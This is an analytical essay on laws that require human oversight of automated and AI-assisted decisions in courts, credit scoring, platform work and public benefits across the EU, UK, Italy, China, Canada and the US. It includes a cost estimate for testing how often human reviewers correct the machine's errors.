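In 2019, Italy's highest administrative court had to decide how much automation to accept in the assignment of teachers. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts across the country. Some were sent to distant provinces to teach subjects or age groups they had never taught, while lower-ranked colleagues later got posts near home. The teachers complained that nobody could explain why and that no official had considered their individual situations.

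In Consiglio di Stato (2019), the court did not object to the absence of an official. It said the state should generally be encouraged to fully automate procedures that apply objective criteria to large numbers of applications and involve no discretion. Officials must exercise any discretion when they design the tool, and must provide a reasonable answer for every possible case, however improbable.

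But the court treated the algorithm as an administrative act, subject to the same legal standards as any other. The state must disclose who made it, how it was made, what priorities it uses and which data it treats as relevant. It must also translate the technical formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges can understand, and a judge must be able to review both the process and whether the rule is reasonable. The ministry lost because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, and that alone invalidated the procedure. The results also appeared to contradict the hiring law, which required the ministry to follow each teacher's order of preference.

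This ancillary obligation is strong, but it does not require a human to approve each decision. It suits a sorting program with fixed rules. A ministry that used a language model to assign teachers would struggle to comply, because it could publish the model's instructions but could not express everything that affects the model's answers as a legal rule.

Italy has since adopted an explicit primary obligation for the courts themselves. Law 132 of 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting judicial measures. It has no exception for small claims or for cases where the parties consent. Until the EU AI Act is fully in effect, the justice ministry must also authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts.

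The law is less demanding about training. The justice minister has to promote courses on AI for judges and arrange training for court staff, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Italy* notes that AI training is not mandatory. A judge can therefore make the decisions reserved for judges without having learned where the software tends to fail. The line between supporting a decision and making it is also unclear. If a program ranks witnesses by credibility, the judge still formally assesses the evidence, but the program has already done much of that assessment. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, finds that how to interpret and apply the law is still deeply uncertain.

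### Chinese courts

Chinese courts have gone further in using AI while keeping a similar formal rule. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, describes a video from late 2019 of a pre-trial meeting at Hangzhou's Internet Court. A computer-generated judge asks the defendant whether he objects to the plaintiff's blockchain evidence, and he says no. Chesterman calls the video partly propaganda. The exchange is also a routine step a clerk could handle, so the video is weak evidence that machines were deciding cases.

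In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that AI must not decide cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Under the opinion, which is L0 on paper, judges may use AI results only for reference and remain responsible for the decision, and users may stop using the AI at any time.

However, some Chinese courts have used software that compares a judge's draft with similar cases and warns her if the proposed result is unusual. The warning can catch a careless sentencing decision. If it also goes to the judge's superiors, she has a reason to avoid triggering it, and the arrangement starts to resemble L1, even without a formal duty to justify a departure. This could affect case law in the way Amoroso and Tamburrini feared, because a judgment that improves on an outdated rule will also look unusual.

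### Judges who signed faulty AI text

A rule that reserves decisions for judges has little effect if they don't check what they sign. In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings with serious errors. Neals's opinion included quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited, and Wingate's order named parties who were not in the lawsuit. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

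The parties' lawyers noticed the errors and so acted as the fail-safe. Both courts had a human decision-maker and a review procedure, but drafts could skip the review. A filing system that blocked each ruling until someone had recorded a check of every citation would have addressed this more directly than another statement that judges are responsible.

AI can also affect a judge's decision when nobody at the court uses it. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. The state's court of appeals suspected that AI had invented them. It set the order aside in June 2025 and fined the lawyer. American judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side, and rules that cover only a court's own software would not apply to AI used in those drafts.

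A judge in Cartagena, Colombia, used AI more carefully in 2023. He asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child should be exempt from fees for his therapy, and quoted the answers in his ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court found in 2024 that the program had not replaced the judge, because he had used it only after reaching his decision. The court still called for guidelines on AI for the judiciary. It could review the judge's use of ChatGPT because he had disclosed it; otherwise, it would have had no easy way to know about it.

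CEPEJ recommends that courts' systems validate legal citations automatically and use only certified official sources. Spain has a separate AI environment for its courts, Kendoj, which, according to The Portugal Post (2026), is designed for tasks such as anonymising documents and comparing precedents. These measures should catch most invented cases. They are less likely to catch a real case that the AI has misdescribed, so somebody still has to read each cited case. At three minutes per citation, checking a ruling with 20 citations takes an hour, which a court has to count when it estimates how much time AI will save.

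CEPEJ also says the state should compensate people harmed by judicial errors or failures of generative AI. This helps those who discover the error. The wife in the Georgia case had to appeal to get the error corrected, and a person without the money or knowledge to appeal might never have learned that the cited cases were invented.

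## Who bears these duties under AI and data protection law?

The wife in the Georgia case could at least appeal to a higher court, but a person denied a loan, a job or a benefit by a program depends mainly on general laws about personal data and AI. Those laws may hold the company that made the program, the organisation that uses it or the state responsible, but seldom the employee who checks the program's output.

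| Law | Primary obligations | Ancillary obligations | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | A human takes part in significant decisions, with exceptions; a human intervenes on request | Information about the logic used; measures to reduce errors | The organisation that decides, or whose score largely determines the decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 4, 14 and 26 | Two people confirm certain biometric matches | Design that allows oversight; competent overseers with authority; support for AI literacy | The maker for design, the user organisation for staffing, both for literacy |
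| EU Platform Work Directive | A human decides to suspend or dismiss a worker; a human reviews decisions on request | Enough overseers, with training, authority and job protection | The platform |
| UK data protection law | A human intervenes on request | Information; a chance to comment and to contest | The organisation that decides |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | A human makes the final decision at the two higher impact levels | Documentation, training and testing | The federal department |

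### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still let a machine decide if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person can then give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. These exceptions therefore work like L2 on the judicial ladder, where a human reviews the decision only if somebody asks.

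An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the machine proposes, or by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. The second arrangement came before the EU's Court of Justice in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first chance to interpret the article. A German woman failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA described its methods only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

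The court held that the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew strongly on it. A low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman could not have got an explanation, since SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank would not have known how the score worked. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Ruth Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the duty to comply therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

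This gives the duty to the party with the knowledge to fulfil it, but leaves some doubt about when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores is weak evidence, because an accurate score reflects the same facts a careful banker would consider, and a banker who ignored it might also refuse most of them. A better test is how the bank treats low-scoring applicants whose other documents contradict the score. If it refuses nearly all of them too, its staff are probably not deciding much.

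The court strengthened the right to an explanation in 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. It ruled that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

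### Makers and users under the AI Act

The EU AI Act divides oversight duties between a system's "provider", usually the company that developed it, and its "deployer", the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

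The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit and law enforcement among the high-risk uses, which also include decisions about eligibility for public benefits. Almost all the requirements in the two articles are ancillary, meaning that they ensure somebody could overrule the system but don't require anyone to consider a particular decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities from it.

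Article 4, on training, applies to all AI systems. It used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, weakened this duty. Providers and deployers now need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reasons include the burden on smaller firms. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, so the change matters most for systems that are not high-risk.

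The amendment also postponed Articles 14 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for most of the high-risk uses above, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national bodies to check compliance were not in place on time.

Systems already in use by then come under these rules only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. An employer that installs hiring software in November 2027 and doesn't change its design may therefore never have to meet Article 26 for it. This gives employers a reason to buy early and avoid major improvements, though AI products change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

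### Suspending a courier

The Platform Work Directive is much more direct. It requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. The directive covers companies such as delivery and taxi apps, whose software assigns work to people and monitors how they do it. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

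Suppose an app flags a courier for possibly faking deliveries. The app may alert a manager but may not lock him out by itself. If the manager suspends him, the platform must give him written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. He can ask for a review and must get a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate him if correction is no longer possible.

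The directive's supporting obligations are also stronger than those in the AI Act. Platforms need enough staff to oversee their systems effectively, and those staff must have the training and authority to override a decision. The directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so, while the AI Act has no equivalent protection. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains exactly how companies should provide the competent, trained overseer the Act requires, or how anyone will enforce that requirement.

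Platforms will object that a human decision takes time when a passenger reports an assault at night. A large platform can keep a manager on duty overnight, and a worker's livelihood seems important enough to justify the cost, though a small platform may find this harder. The duty to employ enough overseers should stop managers from approving 200 suspensions in an hour, but the directive doesn't set a minimum number.

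### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation can usually let a machine make a significant decision alone if it provides safeguards. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of that Act requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other data, the organisation's main obligation has therefore moved from before the decision to after it. Most of the changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026).

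Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone who applies the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean* explains that, in effect, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that, under draft guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator, the involvement must also be active and not tokenistic.

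Many organisations seem to fail this test without realising it. The ICO looked at employers who described their recruitment software as supporting human decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the software was often making the decisions without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply the concept of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

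The mistake matters because human review has two legal roles. *Humans in the lead* (2026), Shoosmiths' report for London's councils, distinguishes review before a decision, which determines whether the decision counts as solely automated, from review afterwards, which is one of the safeguards required if it does. A council whose staff properly consider every case therefore doesn't owe applicants the four safeguards. But a council whose staff sign without looking can wrongly claim the same exemption, and an applicant who receives a letter with an official's name on it can't tell whether that official considered the case. It would be safer to offer the safeguards in both cases. This would add little work for a careful council, because few of its decisions should need correcting.

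Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stricter rules. In its September 2026 report, quoted in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee says that merely having a human in the loop is not enough. The reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, who advises the government on science, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view.

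The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever can best prevent the harm. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's proposed AI Bill would give everyone in the supply chain due diligence duties for high-risk systems, and would require approval before anyone supplied or used a system that posed a high risk to human rights.

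The committee's principle supports holding developers responsible for a misleading display or an undisclosed weakness. The user organisation still keeps most of its duties, because only it, as the employer, can limit a reviewer to three minutes per file. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, but Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) noted on 1 December that none had appeared.

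### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government has adopted something close to bridge rules. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them, so a system is still covered if an official signs the decision. Before using a system, a department answers a published questionnaire about the decision, the people it affects, the data and the technology. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, from level I, where the effects are slight and easy to reverse, to level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible.

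The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV people must intervene at specified points and a human must make the final decision. Other duties increase with the level. For example, staff need only documentation at level II, but must complete training courses at level III and repeat them at level IV.

This approach is easier to apply than a general demand for meaningful involvement, because an official can work out what a particular system requires. But it is coarser than the weapons ladder, since it either requires a human to make the final decision or requires no human involvement.

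The scoring also allows a department to deduct 15% from its impact score if it earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risks, for instance by consulting experts and checking its data. If a system scores 58%, which is level III, the deduction brings it to about 49%, which is level II, and a human decision is no longer required. This replaces a primary obligation with ancillary ones, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably reject. It may be reasonable if the only purpose of the human was to catch errors, but it also means that an applicant's case can be decided without anyone considering it.

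The directive also doesn't bind private companies or Canada's provinces, which run most welfare programmes. Departments score themselves, but they publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least challenge a score that looks too low.

### A refused benefit

Suppose a cleaner in an EU city applies for housing benefit. The city uses software from a private company to compare applicants' bank records with their declared income. The cleaner's sister has been repaying her for a loan in monthly instalments. The software counts these payments as wages and recommends refusal. The caseworker has 80 files to finish in a seven-hour day, or about five minutes each. He sees a high income figure, accepts the recommendation and signs the refusal letter.

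Under the GDPR, the refusal clearly affects her significantly, so the dispute would be about whether a machine alone made the decision. The city would say the caseworker made it. She could reply that the software's output largely determined the result, as SCHUFA's score did. The comparison is not exact, because SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations. A court might also treat the caseworker's five minutes as real involvement. Her best evidence would be records of how often he had rejected a recommendation and what he had opened before signing.

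If she wins that argument, the refusal was lawful only if a law authorises automated refusals and contains suitable safeguards. Under such a law, she can demand human intervention, explain the transfers and contest the result, because the CJEU counts these rights among the minimum safeguards the law must contain. But the GDPR doesn't require the official who reviews the refusal to be someone other than the first official, or to have more than five minutes. If she loses the argument, she must rely on the ordinary right to appeal against an official decision.

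The AI Act would help at an earlier stage. Software that assesses eligibility for benefits is high-risk, so its maker would have to design it to let the caseworker interpret the result. A good display would list the deposits it had counted as wages and mark any from a person with the same surname. The city would have to train the caseworker and give him the authority to disagree. It would also have to tell her that it used AI, and explain the AI's role in the decision if she asked. But if the city installed the software in 2026 and hasn't changed its design significantly, the design and staffing duties may not apply until August 2030.

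Even after that, the city could have a clear display, a trained caseworker and a written policy letting him overrule the software, and still refuse her benefit by mistake because he has no time to check her case. Neither law requires the city to measure how many wrong refusals its caseworkers catch. Regulators could usefully interpret the duty to provide "necessary support" in Article 26 as including enough time.

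### Who pays for a breach

Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 22. Under the AI Act, the limit for breaching most duties of makers and users is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, though small firms face the lower of the two. Each EU country decides whether its public authorities can be fined. Taxpayers would bear a fine on the city, so an order to stop using the software or reopen past refusals would probably do more good.

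The cleaner can claim compensation under the GDPR for an unlawful refusal. The organisation that controls the data avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The AI Act creates no separate right to damages, and in 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made such claims easier to prove. New EU rules on defective products cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not cover the rent she couldn't pay.

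At least formally, the caseworker is in a better position than the reviewers whom Elish calls moral crumple zones. As an employee following instructions, he is normally neither the GDPR's "controller" nor the AI Act's "deployer", so regulators would fine his employer. But his manager can still discipline him for a mistake that was likely because he had only five minutes, and only the Platform Work Directive protects overseers who slow work down by disagreeing. The software company may have limited its own liability by contract. If so, the city bears most of the risk, although it might have had no way to discover how the software classified deposits.

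### Proof of oversight and its cost

The laws described here require competence, authority, training or a right of review, all of which an organisation can show on paper. None requires an organisation to measure regularly how often its reviewers correct the machine. The Platform Work Directive comes closest, requiring platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years. A platform could use that evaluation to test its reviewers, but the directive doesn't explicitly require this. Crick reports that Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules draws on a review of 41 policies, so the weakness is probably widespread.

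*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) suggests that the law's vocabulary is part of the problem. It distinguishes between people who only monitor a system, people who make a single decision at the end, and people who work with the system throughout, and argues that UK and EU law should recognise how differently these arrangements work. A legal test based only on the arrangement would still be incomplete, because a reviewer with real power to decide at the end may catch 10% of errors or 70%.

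The main objection to requiring proof is cost. EU legislators weakened the training duty because of it, but one part of the cost, staff time, is easy to estimate. Suppose staff at a national agency review 200,000 proposed refusals a year at five minutes each, or about 16,700 hours in total. To test the reviewers, the agency mixes in 400 refusals it knows to be wrong and 400 it knows to be right. Reviewing these takes 67 hours. If preparing each file takes half an hour, the test takes about 467 hours in total, or 3% of the time the agency already spends on review. The agency could then estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share of wrong refusals that reviewers correct.

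For a town with 2,000 proposed refusals a year, the same test would take nearly three times as long as the reviews. Small organisations could share a test with others that use the same software, or the software's maker could run one for all its customers. A shared test would be less informative about a particular town, whose caseworkers may be busier than average, but it would detect a display that misleads caseworkers everywhere.

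The greater cost comes when reviewers miss errors. Suppose the national agency finds that reviewers correct 30% of wrong refusals when they spend five minutes on each case, and would correct 60% with fifteen. If 5% of its proposed refusals are wrong, the extra time would save 3,000 people a year from losing a benefit they are owed. It would take another 33,000 hours, or roughly 11 hours for each person helped. At €40 an hour, that is about €440 per person, which may be less than two months' benefit. This leaves out correct refusals that reviewers would wrongly overturn, but also the cost of appeals and of the debts and evictions that wrong refusals can cause.

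Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how expensive the alternative can be. From 2015, the government used software that averaged people's annual income to decide whether they had been overpaid benefits, and largely removed the officials who had checked such cases. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, and later had to refund what it had collected and pay compensation. Officials already knew that averaging could give the wrong answer for people with irregular earnings, so a test alone would not have been enough. But a duty to publish the error rate would have made the problem much harder to ignore.

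Cost is a good reason to exempt small organisations and decisions that are easy to reverse, but a weak reason to exempt an agency that refuses thousands of people an income and cites human review as their protection. Britain wouldn't need a new Act to impose a test on such agencies, because ministers can already specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful. They could say that review of large-scale benefit refusals counts only if the agency has measured how many errors the review corrects. But a less careful minister could use the same power to declare a five-minute check sufficient.
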